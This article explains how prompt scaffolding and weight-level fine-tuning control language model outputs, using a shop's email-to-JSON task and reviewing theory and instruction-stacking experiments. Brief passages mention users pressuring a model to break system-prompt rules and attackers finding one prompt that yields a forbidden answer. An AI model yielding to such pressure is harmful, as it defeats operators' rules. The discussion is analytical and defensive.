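# Prompt scaffolding versus weight-level training for controlling language model outputs

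## Two ways to control a language model's output

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots and coding assistants, continues text one token at a time. A token is a word or piece of a word. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software draws one token from that distribution and appends it to the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. People who build on such a model usually want a narrower range of answers than it would give by default, such as answers in a fixed format that another program can read. The two main ways to get them are to change the text the model receives before it answers and to train the model further, which changes the model itself.

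The prompt is the text a model receives before it answers. The system prompt is the part that a developer or operator writes, and it comes before anything the user says. The model itself consists of weights, which are numbers, often many billions of them, that are set during training and stay fixed while people use the model. Prompt scaffolding means controlling the output through the prompt alone, and weight-level training, or fine-tuning, means any further training that changes the weights.

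### The notation

Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, put both means into one expression, which (with the terms in a slightly different order) reads:

y ~ π_θ(y | φ, x)

The answer y is drawn from a probability distribution π that depends on the weights θ, the prompt φ and the input x. The model receives φ and x joined into a single text, and in everyday use "prompt" covers both. The notation separates them because a developer writes φ once, while x changes with every request.

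Since the model produces its answer one token at a time, the probability of a whole answer is a product:

π_θ(y | φ, x) = π_θ(y₁ | φ, x) · π_θ(y₂ | φ, x, y₁) · π_θ(y₃ | φ, x, y₁, y₂) · …

Each token depends on the prompt and every earlier token of the answer, so a bad opening can make the rest worse. The software also picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, unless the operator has set it to always take the most likely one. A model may therefore follow a rule on one trial and break it on the next, so controlling its output means changing the probabilities of different answers.

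Prompt scaffolding changes only the text φ, while weight-level training changes the weights θ. Tiwari and colleagues call φ the "fast weights" and θ the "slow weights", because text is easy to rewrite for each task, whereas changing θ takes more resources and the change persists across tasks. *From Instruction to Output* (Zaib and Alhazmi, 2026) describes a similar trade-off. Prompting needs no training and adapts quickly to a new goal, but fine-tuning gives more consistent output if there is enough computation and data for it. More fundamentally, only training changes the set of outputs a model can produce.

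### Emails into records

Take a shop that receives emails from customers and wants each one as a record in JSON, a text format with named fields that other programs can read. An answer that must fit a fixed form of this kind is a structured output. One customer writes that the kettle from order 48213 sparks when switched on, and asks for a refund. The shop wants this:

`{"order": "48213", "category": "fault", "urgent": true, "summary": "Kettle sparks when switched on; customer wants a refund."}`

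Every record has to obey five rules.

1. The answer is one JSON object with the fields order, category, urgent and summary, and no text around it.
2. The category is refund, delivery, fault or other.
3. The order number stands exactly as in the email, or is null if the email gives none.
4. The summary has at most 20 words.
5. The urgent field is true only if the email reports a danger to somebody's safety, whatever the customer asks for.

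The email is x and the record is y. The simplest form of scaffolding is to list all five rules in the system prompt. This takes a few minutes, and the shop can revise the wording the same afternoon.

It can also add demonstrations, which are worked examples that each pair an email with its correct record. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, called a prompt with several demonstrations "few-shot" and one with only an instruction "zero-shot". They typically used 10 to 100 demonstrations, as many as fitted into their model's 2,048-token limit. Learning a task from the prompt, with the weights unchanged, is called in-context learning. Demonstrations are good at clarifying what rules leave vague. The kettle email could plausibly count as a refund or as a fault, and two or three worked examples may show which is correct more clearly than a paragraph of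 definitions. However, demonstrations take up room in every request.

Decomposition splits the task into stages, each with its own prompt. One call to the model might extract the order number and category, another judge whether anyone is in danger, and a third write the summary, after which ordinary code assembles the record. Each prompt then contains only a rule or two. The shop pays for three calls instead of one, and if one stage uses another's output, mistakes in the earlier stage carry over to the later one. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (Dingler, 2026) describes customer-support systems with separate prompts for routing, answering, choosing tools, safety review and summarising.

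Prompt optimisation can write φ automatically by searching for a prompt that scores better on a task. Dingler tried it on a job much like the shop's, grading support tickets by severity. The starting instruction, which specified only the output format, got six of eight tickets right. An optimiser examined the failures, inferred a severity scale from the examples and added it to the instruction, which then got seven right. One extra ticket out of eight is weak evidence of improvement. Every version misgraded one ticket that lay on the border between two grades, where the scale itself was ambiguous. Training would presumably have had the same problem.

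For supervised fine-tuning, the shop would collect perhaps two thousand emails with their correct records, though the right number varies considerably by task. Training software then adjusts θ to make those records more probable by lowering the average of −log π_θ(y | φ, x) over the collected pairs. The demonstrations then influence the output through the weights instead of the prompt.

Reinforcement learning requires a way to score answers, but it doesn't require correct answers. The model writes several records for the same email, a program or a person scores each one, and training makes the better ones more likely. The version that Tiwari and colleagues use subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that four records for the kettle email follow 5, 5, 4 and 2 of the rules. The average is 4, so the records receive about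 +0.8, +0.8, 0 and −1.6. Training makes the first two more likely and the last one less likely, while the record with the average score has no direct effect. Direct preference optimisation is a related method, which *A Cracked Mirror* (2026) describes as training on pairs of preferred and less-preferred responses.

Neither kind of training has to change every weight. *BaLoRA* (2026) describes low-rank adapters, which leave the original weights frozen and add the product of two thin matrices to each large one. Training adjusts only the thin matrices, and the developer can later merge their product into the model so that it needs no extra computation to run. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536 numbers to train instead of 16.8 million. According to research surveyed in *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), such adapters perform about as well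 as full updates in reinforcement learning.

Constrained decoding is a third means of control, and it changes neither φ nor θ. Before each token is drawn, software sets the probability of every token that would break the required form to zero. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decode-Time Grammars* that this rules out bad tokens, while prompting and fine-tuning only make them less likely. For the shop, it would guarantee the JSON form, the use of the four categories and, with some effort, the word limit. It could also restrict the order field to numbers in the email, much as Zhang and colleagues' method rebuilds the constraint during generation from the names valid at that point. The model might still pick the customer's telephone number. Constrained decoding also can't determine whether a sparking kettle endangers anyone, because it checks only the form of the output, not its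 meaning.

### What "reliable" can mean

A claim that a method makes a model reliable is hard to assess without knowing which pass rate it refers to. The per-instruction pass rate is the share of individual instructions that the answers obey. The joint pass rate is the share of answers that obey all their instructions. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test of models on several simultaneous constraints, defines the joint criterion as a product: each constraint gets a 1 or a 0, and the answer passes only if the product is 1. The two rates can differ greatly. If every record the shop receives broke exactly one of the five rules, the per-instruction rate would be 80% and the joint rate would be zero. The joint rate is the relevant one for a database that rejects faulty records.

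The chance that a model obeys every rule in a prompt falls quickly as rules are added, even if it obeys each one reliably. If a prompt contains ten rules and the model obeys each 95% of the time, with independent failures, it will obey all ten about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). For the shop's five rules, the figure is about 77%. To obey all ten rules 95% of the time, the model would have to obey each one about 99.5% of the time.

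Without the assumption of independence, ten rules that are each followed 95% of the time could all be followed together in anywhere from 50% of answers, if no two failures fall in the same answer, to 95%, if the failures always coincide. Real failures seem to be fairly close to independent. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models and found an average correlation of 0.067 between the failures of two rules. When given eight rules, the models obeyed single rules about 41% of the time and all eight 5.7% of the time. Multiplying the pooled average would wrongly predict less than 0.1% for all eight, because the models differ greatly in strength and a few strong ones presumably account for most of the complete successes. Xu and colleagues compared the product of the individual success rates with the observed joint rate for each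 of 14 models separately. All of them did somewhat better than independence predicts, by about 3 percentage points with two constraints and 6 with three. Xu and colleagues attribute this to some tasks being hard in every respect, which makes failures cluster in the same answers.

There are also exceptions in the other direction. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) reports that roughly one in ten of the rule pairs that a model could satisfy together fail more often than their separate rates predict. It also reports that a demand for JSON is the most common source of such clashes, which is inconvenient for the shop. The 60% figure is a rough estimate of the effect of stacking rules, and it can be too low or too high for a particular set.

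Pass rates on a fixed set of prompts also don't measure several kinds of stability. One is stability under rewording, since "at most 20 words" and "no more than 20 words" should have the same effect. A strict test counts a task as passed only if the model succeeds on every variant. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) cites a study in which scores under such a test fell by 18% for the most robust model and 62% for the least robust. Another is persistence over a long conversation, where a rule from the opening message should still hold fifty turns later. This is rarely a problem for the shop's emails, which arrive one at a time, but it would be for a support chat.

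The last is resistance to pressure. A customer can write "mark this as urgent or I will cancel", which competes with the shop's own instruction. Developers handle such conflicts with an instruction hierarchy, a rule under which the system prompt outranks the user and the user outranks text that the model's tools bring in. An average pass rate is a poor measure of this resistance, because a model that keeps the urgency rule on 99% of ordinary emails may still fail against one determined person who can send a hundred versions and needs only one to succeed.

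### From demonstrations to instructions

Until 2020, developers usually adapted a language model by fine-tuning it separately for each task on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues at OpenAI then showed with GPT-3, a model of 175 billion weights, that a prompt could sometimes replace this fine-tuning. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly from an instruction alone, 68.0% with one demonstration and 71.2% with several. These scores matched or beat those of fine-tuned systems at the time, but on many other tasks GPT-3 scored well below such systems.

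GPT-3 had learned only to predict text, and it was better at continuing a pattern than at following instructions. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google (2021) trained a model to follow instructions. They rephrased 62 existing datasets as written instructions, fine-tuned a model with 137 billion weights on them, and tested it on types of task left out of the training. Without any demonstrations, the trained model beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. When the researchers kept the training tasks but removed the instructions, performance on unseen tasks was much worse. Training with instructions also made models with 8 billion weights or fewer worse at unseen tasks than they had been before.

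OpenAI took this further with InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The researchers hired 40 contractors to write example answers, and used supervised fine-tuning on about 13,000 prompts to teach GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked the model's outputs, and the researchers used the rankings to train a second model to predict which answer a person would prefer. Finally, they trained the fine-tuned model with reinforcement learning, using those predictions as the reward. People preferred InstructGPT's outputs to plain GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons, and to those of GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt in 71%. InstructGPT also followed explicit constraints more reliably. Most of the judges were contractors who had supplied training data, but those who had supplied none preferred InstructGPT at about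 the same rate.

IFEval, released in 2023, tests how well models follow directions, using about 500 prompts with instructions that a program can check. The best models now score close to its ceiling, so newer tests combine several constraints in one prompt. In 2024 OpenAI began to offer constrained decoding. *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* says that OpenAI also trained its models to understand complicated formats better, so even this product relies partly on weight-level training.

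The same history makes prompting and training hard to separate cleanly. In-context learning from demonstrations appeared in GPT-3 without any special training for it, so a prompt can exert some control over a model trained only to predict text. But instruction tuning helps models a great deal in following written rules, so the shop that types five rules into a system prompt relies on training that someone else has already done. Fine-tuning doesn't remove the prompt either, since, as Dingler notes, a fine-tuned model still receives one each time it is used. An experiment that compares prompting with training on a current model therefore compares the model's existing training with one more round of it.

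## Theory: what a prompt can do to fixed weights

The weights θ determine a probability distribution over answers for every possible input text. A prompt φ selects one of these distributions, while training changes the whole set. Theorists have tried to work out how wide a range of distributions prompts can select, and their results depend heavily on what they count as a prompt.

A hard prompt consists of real tokens, like the shop's five rules. The model first converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. To make a soft prompt, a developer uses training data to tune such vectors directly, and the results may not match any word. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), by Li and Liang, tunes vectors at every layer of the model and reports good text generation from a very small trained prefix. All three methods leave θ fixed.

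Prompt scaffolding uses only hard prompts. Dingler classes soft prompts as model training because nobody can read them and because tuning them requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial service usually lack. Soft prompts still matter here because much of the mathematics is about them. Every hard prompt is also a soft prompt made up of its tokens' vectors, so anything that is impossible with soft prompts is also impossible with hard prompts. But a soft prompt may be able to do something that no sequence of real tokens can.

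### A prompt as evidence about the task

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, treat pretraining as practice on many tasks. Each training text comes from some task τ, which occurs with probability P(τ), and training rewards good prediction of the next token. The best possible predictor for such data is a mixture:

P(next token | text so far) = Σ_τ P(next token | τ, text so far) · P(τ | text so far)

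Each task contributes its own prediction, weighted by how probable that task is given the text so far. By Bayes' rule, a task gains weight when it predicted the earlier text well. "I didn't enjoy the movie" could be followed by more of the review, a label such as "negative", or a French translation. If the text opens with "Translate into French", nearly all the weight moves to translation. On this account, a prompt only shifts probability among the tasks in the mixture from pretraining, without adding new ones.

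Genewein and colleagues show that if the target is a single task to which pretraining gave a probability above zero, some sufficiently long hard prompt makes the ideal predictor match it. Enough typical data from the task would work as the prompt, because the weight on every competing task shrinks towards zero. They also show that prompting can fail when the target is itself a mixture of tasks, or when it is a substantially new task that requires behaviour unlike that of any predictor in the pretraining mixture.

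Their example uses coins. Every training sequence comes from a coin whose bias, meaning its probability of heads, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The ideal predictor is then Laplace's rule, by which the probability of heads after h heads in n tosses is

(h + 1) / (n + 2)

A prompt of 1,000 tosses with 200 heads makes this predictor behave almost exactly like a coin that lands heads with probability 0.2. It predicts heads on the next toss with probability 201/1,002, or 0.2006, and even ten heads in a row would raise that only to 0.208.

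Now suppose the target is an even mixture of two coins, one with a 0.2 probability of heads and the other 0.8. Somebody picks one at random and keeps tossing it. The first prediction for heads should be 0.5. One head makes the 0.8 coin four times as probable as the other, so the next prediction should be 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. After ten heads in a row, the coin is almost certainly the 0.8 one, and the prediction should be about 0.8.

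Any prompt for this target must contain as many heads as tails, because otherwise the first prediction would not be 0.5. With k of each, Laplace's rule gives a probability of heads of (k + 2)/(2k + 3) after one more head and (k + 11)/(2k + 12) after ten more.

| Prompt | After one head | After ten heads |
|---|---|---|
| Target: even mixture of 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| None | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 1 head, 1 tail | 0.60 | 0.86 |
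| 2 heads, 2 tails | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| 10 heads, 10 tails | 0.52 | 0.66 |

No row matches the target in both columns, and no larger k would help. The prediction after one head falls as k grows, so the empty prompt comes closest to 0.68, but its prediction after ten heads is far too high. Balanced prompts fail because they are evidence for a coin of bias 0.5, which the target rules out. More generally, the predictor's distribution over biases has a single peak whatever the prompt, and the mixture needs two.

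Genewein and colleagues then tested real networks, a one-layer transformer (the architecture of current language models) and an LSTM, an older design. They pretrained both on sequences of 100 tosses and adapted them with prefixes of length six. None of the 64 possible hard prefixes reached the optimum for the single 0.2 coin, which is unsurprising because six tosses are consistent with a wide range of biases. A soft prompt of six vectors did reach it. No prefix reached the optimum for the mixture, even when they lengthened the soft prompt to 25 vectors. Training all the weights succeeded on both networks, and low-rank adapters succeeded on the transformer.

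The Bayesian argument doesn't strictly cover soft prompts, because vectors that match no token are unlike anything in the training data. A soft prompt brought an untrained transformer's predictions surprisingly close to the two-coin mixture, but they got worse quickly beyond the 50 tosses used to tune the prompt. Nobody yet knows how far such effects extend.

It is also unclear how much of the negative result carries over to a large language model. The single peak comes from the coin predictor's pretraining, in which every bias was equally likely. A predictor pretrained on two coins, with biases of 1/3 and 2/3, still assigns probability to both after a balanced prompt. Genewein and colleagues also describe a predictor whose training sequences each begin with a program that specifies the distribution of the rest. A short prompt can make that predictor match any mixture of coins. As they acknowledge,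 this construction is artificial and unrelated to how developers pretrain current models. But instruction tuning uses examples that begin with a description of the text to follow, which seems much closer to this construction than to bare coin tosses. The first negative case may therefore not apply to a model tuned on instructions such as "half of these should be complaints and half compliments."

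The second case is difficult to apply because nobody has a full description of what a large model learned in pretraining. A coin of bias 0.2 doesn't count as new merely because that exact value never came up in training, and the boundary between familiar and new is far less clear for a model trained on much of the internet. The derivation also assumes that training ran to convergence on a network flexible enough to represent the ideal predictor. Reinforcement learning departs further from the derivation, since it maximises a score instead of predicting text. The account is probably more useful for explaining why prompts are good at choosing between familiar tasks than for identifying which tasks a particular model lacks.

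### What attention allows

A second group of results comes from the way transformers combine information from different tokens. A transformer processes text in layers. In each layer it computes three vectors for every position: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at position i with the key at each position j, up to and including i itself, to get a score s_ij. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

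A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_r exp(s_ir)

In attention, the output at position i is the average of the values, weighted by A_ij. In "the kettle sparks when I fill it", most of the weight at "it" might fall on "kettle", so the output at "it" would include information about the kettle. Each layer usually runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel, and a small network called an MLP then processes each position separately.

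Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, asked what happens to these weights when a prefix comes before the content. The prefix adds terms to the sum in the denominator and leaves the scores between content tokens alone. If the prefix takes a share a_i of the weight at position i, the rest shrinks in proportion:

new A_ij = (1 − a_i) · A_ij

new output = (1 − a_i) · old output + a_i · (average of the prefix's values)

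If a position gives attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three content tokens, and a prefix then takes half the total, the new weights are 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, still in the ratio 6:3:1. Within that layer, a prefix can therefore add a bias that pulls the output towards its own values, but it can't give the second token more weight than the first. Training can, because it changes the matrices that produce the queries and keys.

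Petrov and colleagues tested whether this matters for learning by training a transformer with one layer and one head to sort ten digits in ascending order, which it did with 91% accuracy. Full fine-tuning then taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but training a prefix instead gave 0%. The original model attended most to the smallest numbers first, and descending order requires the opposite.

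Prefixes did much better when the model had already learned the skill. After pretraining on an even blend of four tasks (sorting up, sorting down, adding one, adding two), a model produced each kind of answer about a quarter of the time, since nothing in the input indicated which was wanted. A trained prefix raised accuracy on the chosen task to between 90% and 98%. With a prefix, a model could also sort a list and add one to each number with 93% accuracy, though it had never had to do both together. But when the task was to replace each number with its count in the list, prefixes got at most 1%, while a low-rank adapter with as many trainable parameters as a prefix of 12 vectors got 92%. The number of trainable parameters therefore can't explain the difference.

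Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, found an even smaller task that no prompt can make a one-layer model perform. It has two examples, each with a two-token input. The inputs have different first tokens and the same second token, but the correct outputs at the second position differ. The shared token produces the same query both times, so the prompt contributes a vector pointing in the same direction both times. They chose the examples so that no direction works for both outputs, which means no prompt of any length, soft or hard, can produce both. In their experiments, longer soft prompts stopped reducing the error after a certain point, while training the MLP brought it almost to zero.

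Both results are strongest for a single layer. In a deeper model, the bias from the first layer changes the second layer's input, and therefore its queries, keys and values. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) restates the ratio result only for a single layer. Petrov and colleagues argue that a prefix still influences later layers less than training does, because the weights that combine one content token with another remain fixed. They acknowledge that they mostly studied toy problems and leave large models to future work. In the first version, from October 2023, they wrote that prompts and prefixes "cannot learn novel tasks that require new attention patterns", but in the published abstract they wrote more cautiously that these "may not be able to".

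Wang, Chauhan and colleagues' argument extends to several layers only if no attention block or MLP magnifies the difference between two inputs. A model that meets this condition never maps different inputs to the same output, so it can't fit data in which two inputs share an answer. Whether the condition holds depends partly on the size of the prompt's vectors. When they tuned a soft prompt for LLaMA-7B, those vectors kept growing until the training loss levelled off. They interpret this as the prompt pushing against the limit. There is no general reason to expect a deployed model to satisfy the condition.

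Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) directly challenged this in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*. They measured large language models and found that trained prefixes do change attention patterns considerably, but that prefix-tuning still performs poorly. They blame a trade-off in the formula above. If a_i is large, the prefix crowds out the input, and if a_i is small, the prefix has little effect. A long prefix tends to make a_i large, and a long input tends to make it small. They then took the prefix out of the shared denominator and replaced it with a separate trained component. Across six settings with few training examples, this scored 29.4 percentage points higher than ordinary prefix-tuning on average and 8.1 points higher than low-rank adapters.

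This doesn't refute the ratio result, which applies only within one layer for given inputs, but it weakens the case that the result explains prefix-tuning's failures in practice. The improved method is weaker evidence about prompts because its separate component contains a trained matrix that acts on every query, much as an extra piece of network would, and a developer couldn't write an equivalent into a system prompt.

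### Models built to be prompted

The positive theorems seem at first to contradict the results above. Wang, Chauhan and colleagues also prove that prompting can be universal. For any margin of error and any fixed limit on how fast outputs change with the input, a single transformer can approximate every sequence-to-sequence function that meets the limit to within that margin, given a suitable soft prompt for each function.

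The proof shows why this is compatible with the limits. It divides the possible inputs and outputs into a fine grid, which leaves a huge but finite number of functions, and assigns a prompt to each. It then constructs weights that make the model carry out the function assigned to the prompt it is given. Petrov and colleagues use a similar method to show that one soft vector can control a model's answer to every one-token input. The vector stores a table of answers, and the model looks up the right entry. They point out that anyone who already had such a table would not need a learning algorithm.

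Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) later reached a positive result of their own in *Prompting a pretrained transformer can be a universal approximator*. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) say that this result and a 2025 proof by Qiu and colleagues both rely on specially designed transformers. Qiu and colleagues show that prompting is Turing complete for a suitably constructed transformer, which means that for any function a computer can compute, there is a prompt that the model's weights can run as a program to compute it.

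Whether prompting is universal depends on the weights. The constructions prove that a fixed transformer can be fully programmable by prompt, but they don't show that pretraining produces such a model. Today's models can follow unfamiliar written procedures, so they clearly have some of this ability, but the theorems give no way to measure how much.

Some evidence about ordinary models comes from control theory, the study of how inputs can drive a system into a desired state. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava and colleagues (2023) define the reachable set for a given input as every output that some prompt of at most k tokens can make the most likely. They found that a hard prompt of very few tokens can be enough to turn an unlikely next token into the most likely one, even though the models were not designed for this.

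This shows that a prompt can strongly influence the output, but only for one token after one input. The shop needs a single prompt that gives the right record for every email, which is much harder. Petrov and colleagues illustrate the difference by counting. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^V ways to assign a one-token answer to each one-token input, and a one-token hard prompt can select at most V of them. For a vocabulary of three, that is 3 out of 27.

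An attacker has the easier problem, since one prompt that produces one forbidden answer is enough. Petrov and colleagues add that if prompts can only bring out skills a model already has, the success of such attacks suggests that safety training hides unwanted skills without removing them.

### Theorems about prompts in real tokens

Yu and colleagues (September 2026) consider only hard prompts. They represent a task as a finite list of queries with correct answers, and use the same prompt for every query. A prompt succeeds if the average of −log P(answer | prompt, query) is below a chosen limit.

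Their first theorem shows that deciding whether a good prompt exists is NP-complete, provided that its length is at most polynomial in the length of the answers, and that finding the best one is NP-hard. Checking a proposed prompt is quick, but every known method that always finds the best one relies on a search that can grow exponentially. The proof starts with a standard logic puzzle, which is to assign true or false to many variables so that every clause holds. It then constructs a transformer and a task for which a successful prompt exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The result holds even for a single query with a single answer.

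The theorem is about the worst case, and its transformers are built to be difficult. Practical prompt optimisers look for a better prompt, not a provably best one, so the theorem doesn't rule out their success. But it does mean a failed search is poor evidence that no good prompt exists.

The next theorems concern short prompts, meaning prompts whose length grows more slowly than the length of the answer, for example as its square root. For any fixed transformer and long enough answers, such a prompt hardly changes the average loss per token. It may strongly affect the opening of the answer, but its influence fades as the model's own text accumulates. Counting also limits what short prompts can do, since there are far fewer of them than long answers.

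Very long prompts have the opposite defect. Once the prompt is long enough compared with the query and answer, the model gives almost the same probabilities after any two queries with the same length and last token. If a task contains N such queries with N different answers, the average loss is at least about ln N, the same as guessing at random among the N answers. Yu and colleagues prove that some transformers avoid both problems when the prompt's length is proportional to the answer's, but they don't prove this for all transformers or for any that people use.

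Yu and colleagues illustrate these results with 90 problems from a US mathematics competition. The short prompt asked for a strict, step-by-step proof. The proportional prompt was a hint condensed from the problem's solution to about a tenth of its length. The long prompt contained the hints for all 90 problems. The table gives the number of problems solved at the first attempt.

| Prompt | Qwen-7B | Qwen-14B | LLaMA-70B | GPT-OSS-120B |
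|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 19 | 30 | 59 |
| Short | 12 | 19 | 30 | 59 |
| Hint for this problem | 42 | 72 | 75 | 84 |
| Hints for all 90 problems | 30 | 61 | 59 | 77 |

The third row mostly shows that being told part of the solution helps. It also uses a different prompt for every problem, while the theorems are about one prompt for a whole task. The last row is more informative, but it only partly supports the theory. The models did worse than with the right hint alone, and sometimes applied a method meant for another problem. But they still solved many more problems than with no prompt, so the long prompt had not kept them from using the question. The first two rows are identical, which is a little odd for answers drawn at random.

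The length theorems hold in the limit, and the lengths at which they take effect depend on the model. They hold because a fixed model's attention scores are bounded, so enough additional tokens must dilute the attention on any one token. However, in a single head, a token whose score is 15 higher than the rest keeps 97% of the weight among 100,000 others, because exp(15) is about 3.3 million. A trained model that favors the relevant tokens this strongly might not approach the limit at any length it accepts. The theorems also concern only length, and give no reason to expect twenty short rules to be harder to obey than five.

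The last theorem concerns prompts that fit known examples and may fail on new ones. Let L be the maximum length of the prompt, T the size of the vocabulary and N the number of examples. With probability 1 − δ, the success rates of all such prompts on the examples are within ε of their success rates on new data if

N ≥ (√(8L · ln(T + 1)) + √(0.5 · ln(1/δ)))² / ε²

The number of examples needed therefore grows roughly in proportion to the prompt's length. Yu and colleagues also show that this growth can't be avoided in general, because for some models and data, a prompt that is long enough relative to the number of examples can fit them and fail on nearly everything else.

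With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the shop would need about 195,000 emails for a 20-token prompt, and about 2.8 million for a 300-token prompt, to have 95% confidence in an error of at most ten percentage points. These numbers are large because the bound has to hold for every possible prompt, including one selected because it happened to fit the sample. If the shop chooses its prompt first and then tests it on emails it didn't use to write the prompt, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) requires only about 185 emails for the same guarantee, however long the prompt is.

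## Experiments on prompts that stack many instructions

The theorems don't establish how many written rules a trained model can obey at once. Researchers have tried to measure this by giving models longer and longer lists of rules and checking the answers. Each test below consists of one request and one answer. The tests exclude long conversations and users who argue with the system prompt, both of which add difficulties.

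### How developers layer a prompt

Developers usually write a long system prompt in layers. The shop's might look like this:

| Layer | Text |
|---|---|
| Role | You turn customer emails into records for a kitchenware shop. |
| Context | Order numbers have five digits. The workshop handles faults, and the accounts team handles refunds. |
| Rules | Copy the order number exactly, or use null. Set "urgent" to true only if the email reports a danger to somebody's safety. Keep the summary to 20 words. |
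| Format | Answer with one JSON object with the fields order, category, urgent and summary, and no other text. |

The layers help people maintain the prompt, but the model receives them as one text. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) built test prompts in much the same way. Each prompt gives the model the role of a writing assistant, describes a task such as a marketing email, and lists between 1 and 20 requirements. The product description follows in the user's part. They drew the requirements from a pool of 21 that a company might realistically impose, such as keeping sentences under 26 words or giving a reason for every claim. Across five models, compliance depended on the kind of requirement, the number of requirements and their place in the list.

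### From one rule to twenty

*Instruction Stacking Collapse*, from August 2026, describes a test with more artificial rules but exact checks. The researchers wrote 24 instructions about format, length, wording, structure, reasoning and content, then dropped two that needed a model as judge and kept the 22 that a program could check. They drew random stacks of 1 to 20 instructions, 30 stacks for each size, and attached each stack to ten requests for advice. The table gives the per-instruction pass rates.

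| Instructions | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| 5 | 83% | 82% | 85% |
| 16 | 62% | 54% | 26% |
| 20 | 60% | 43% | 20% |

With five instructions, the three models were practically tied, with GPT-5-mini slightly ahead. With sixteen, GPT-5-mini obeyed fewer than half as many as either of the others, a gap that a comparison on short prompts would not have revealed. The ranking also depended on the task. At twenty instructions, the rates on mathematics problems were nearly the same as for advice, but on programming problems GPT-5-mini tied with Sonnet at about 44%, and Gemini came last at 34%.

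### Rules that clash

One answer by GPT-5-mini shows how a single instruction can cause a model to break others. The prompt contained eight instructions, and the model followed four. It produced valid JSON, stayed under 50 words, mentioned a year and used the word "therefore". It failed to include a closing line starting with "Summary:", a title of at most ten words, or a heading called "Assumptions", and it did not write entirely in lower case. Nothing signalled these failures, so a program reading the answer would have received a valid JSON object and continued.

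Two of the four were impossible once the model had chosen JSON, because a JSON object has no room for a markdown heading or a separate line after it. Constrained decoding could guarantee the JSON, but it couldn't make those two possible. The other two were possible, since JSON doesn't require capital letters and an object spread over several lines can begin with a very short line. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* attributes the capital letter to the JSON keys, but its list of impossible pairs doesn't include JSON with lower case.

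That list contains 15 of the 231 possible pairs of the 22 instructions. Nine involve JSON, and another asks for at most 50 words and at least 150. Of the 216 pairs that a model could satisfy, Sonnet failed 26 (12%) significantly more often than its success on the separate instructions predicts. The paper's 95% interval for that share runs from 4.6% to 11.6%, which excludes the 12% estimate and suggests the figure is rough. In one of the 26 pairs, Sonnet always wrote exactly five bullet points and always included a section of assumptions when given each instruction separately, but it never did both together. It could have made the assumptions two of the five bullets, but presumably it listed them in addition.

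Some rules also help each other. Models cited named sources more often when another rule gave the citations a natural place. Which pairs helped or clashed was only weakly correlated between models, with rank correlations of 0.23 to 0.28, so a list of clashing pairs for one model is a poor guide to another.

The impossible pairs also limit the pass rates a model can reach. The researchers didn't screen the random stacks for contradictions, and the 15 pairs imply that no answer can satisfy more than 18 of the 22 instructions. For a stack of twenty, the highest possible pass rate averages about 82%. Even a flawless model would therefore have fallen from 100% to 82%, so contradictions could account for up to half of Sonnet's decline. They explain much less of the decline in GPT-5-mini, which fell the most even though it had the fewest significant clashes (36, against 41 for Sonnet and 48 for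 Gemini). The abstract attributes the decline to conflicts between pairs, but for GPT-5-mini, the weakest model, the number of rules seems to matter more.

To test what models do when two rules conflict, Vasileva included 444 prompts that were impossible to satisfy, such as one that bans the letter "e" and requires the word "telephone". All 15 models tended to include the required word and break the ban. When one rule demanded digits and another forbade them, the models followed the ban. These preferences were stable, but there is no reason to expect them to match a developer's priorities unless the prompt specifies which rule comes first.

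### Why whole answers fail so soon

Vasileva's main test, also from August 2026, removes contradictions from the start. A program assembled prompts with 1 to 12 rules from a pool of 36 types and rejected combinations that no answer could satisfy. Including the impossible prompts, the test made 369,753 checks. The average per-instruction pass rate for k rules closely follows

72% × 0.922^(k − 1)

so each additional rule leaves about 92% of the previous rate. At eight rules this gives the 41% reported earlier, and the joint rate of 5.7% is about seventy times the 0.08% (0.41⁸) that the pooled average would predict.

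Pooling easy and hard cases is enough to produce such a gap, even if every failure is independent. Suppose a model obeys each rule 80% of the time in half of the cases and only 2% of the time in the other half, for an average of 41%. It follows all eight rules in 16.8% of the easy cases (0.8⁸) and almost none of the hard ones, so the pooled joint rate is 8.4%, compared with about 0.08% if the average rate applied to every case (0.41⁸).

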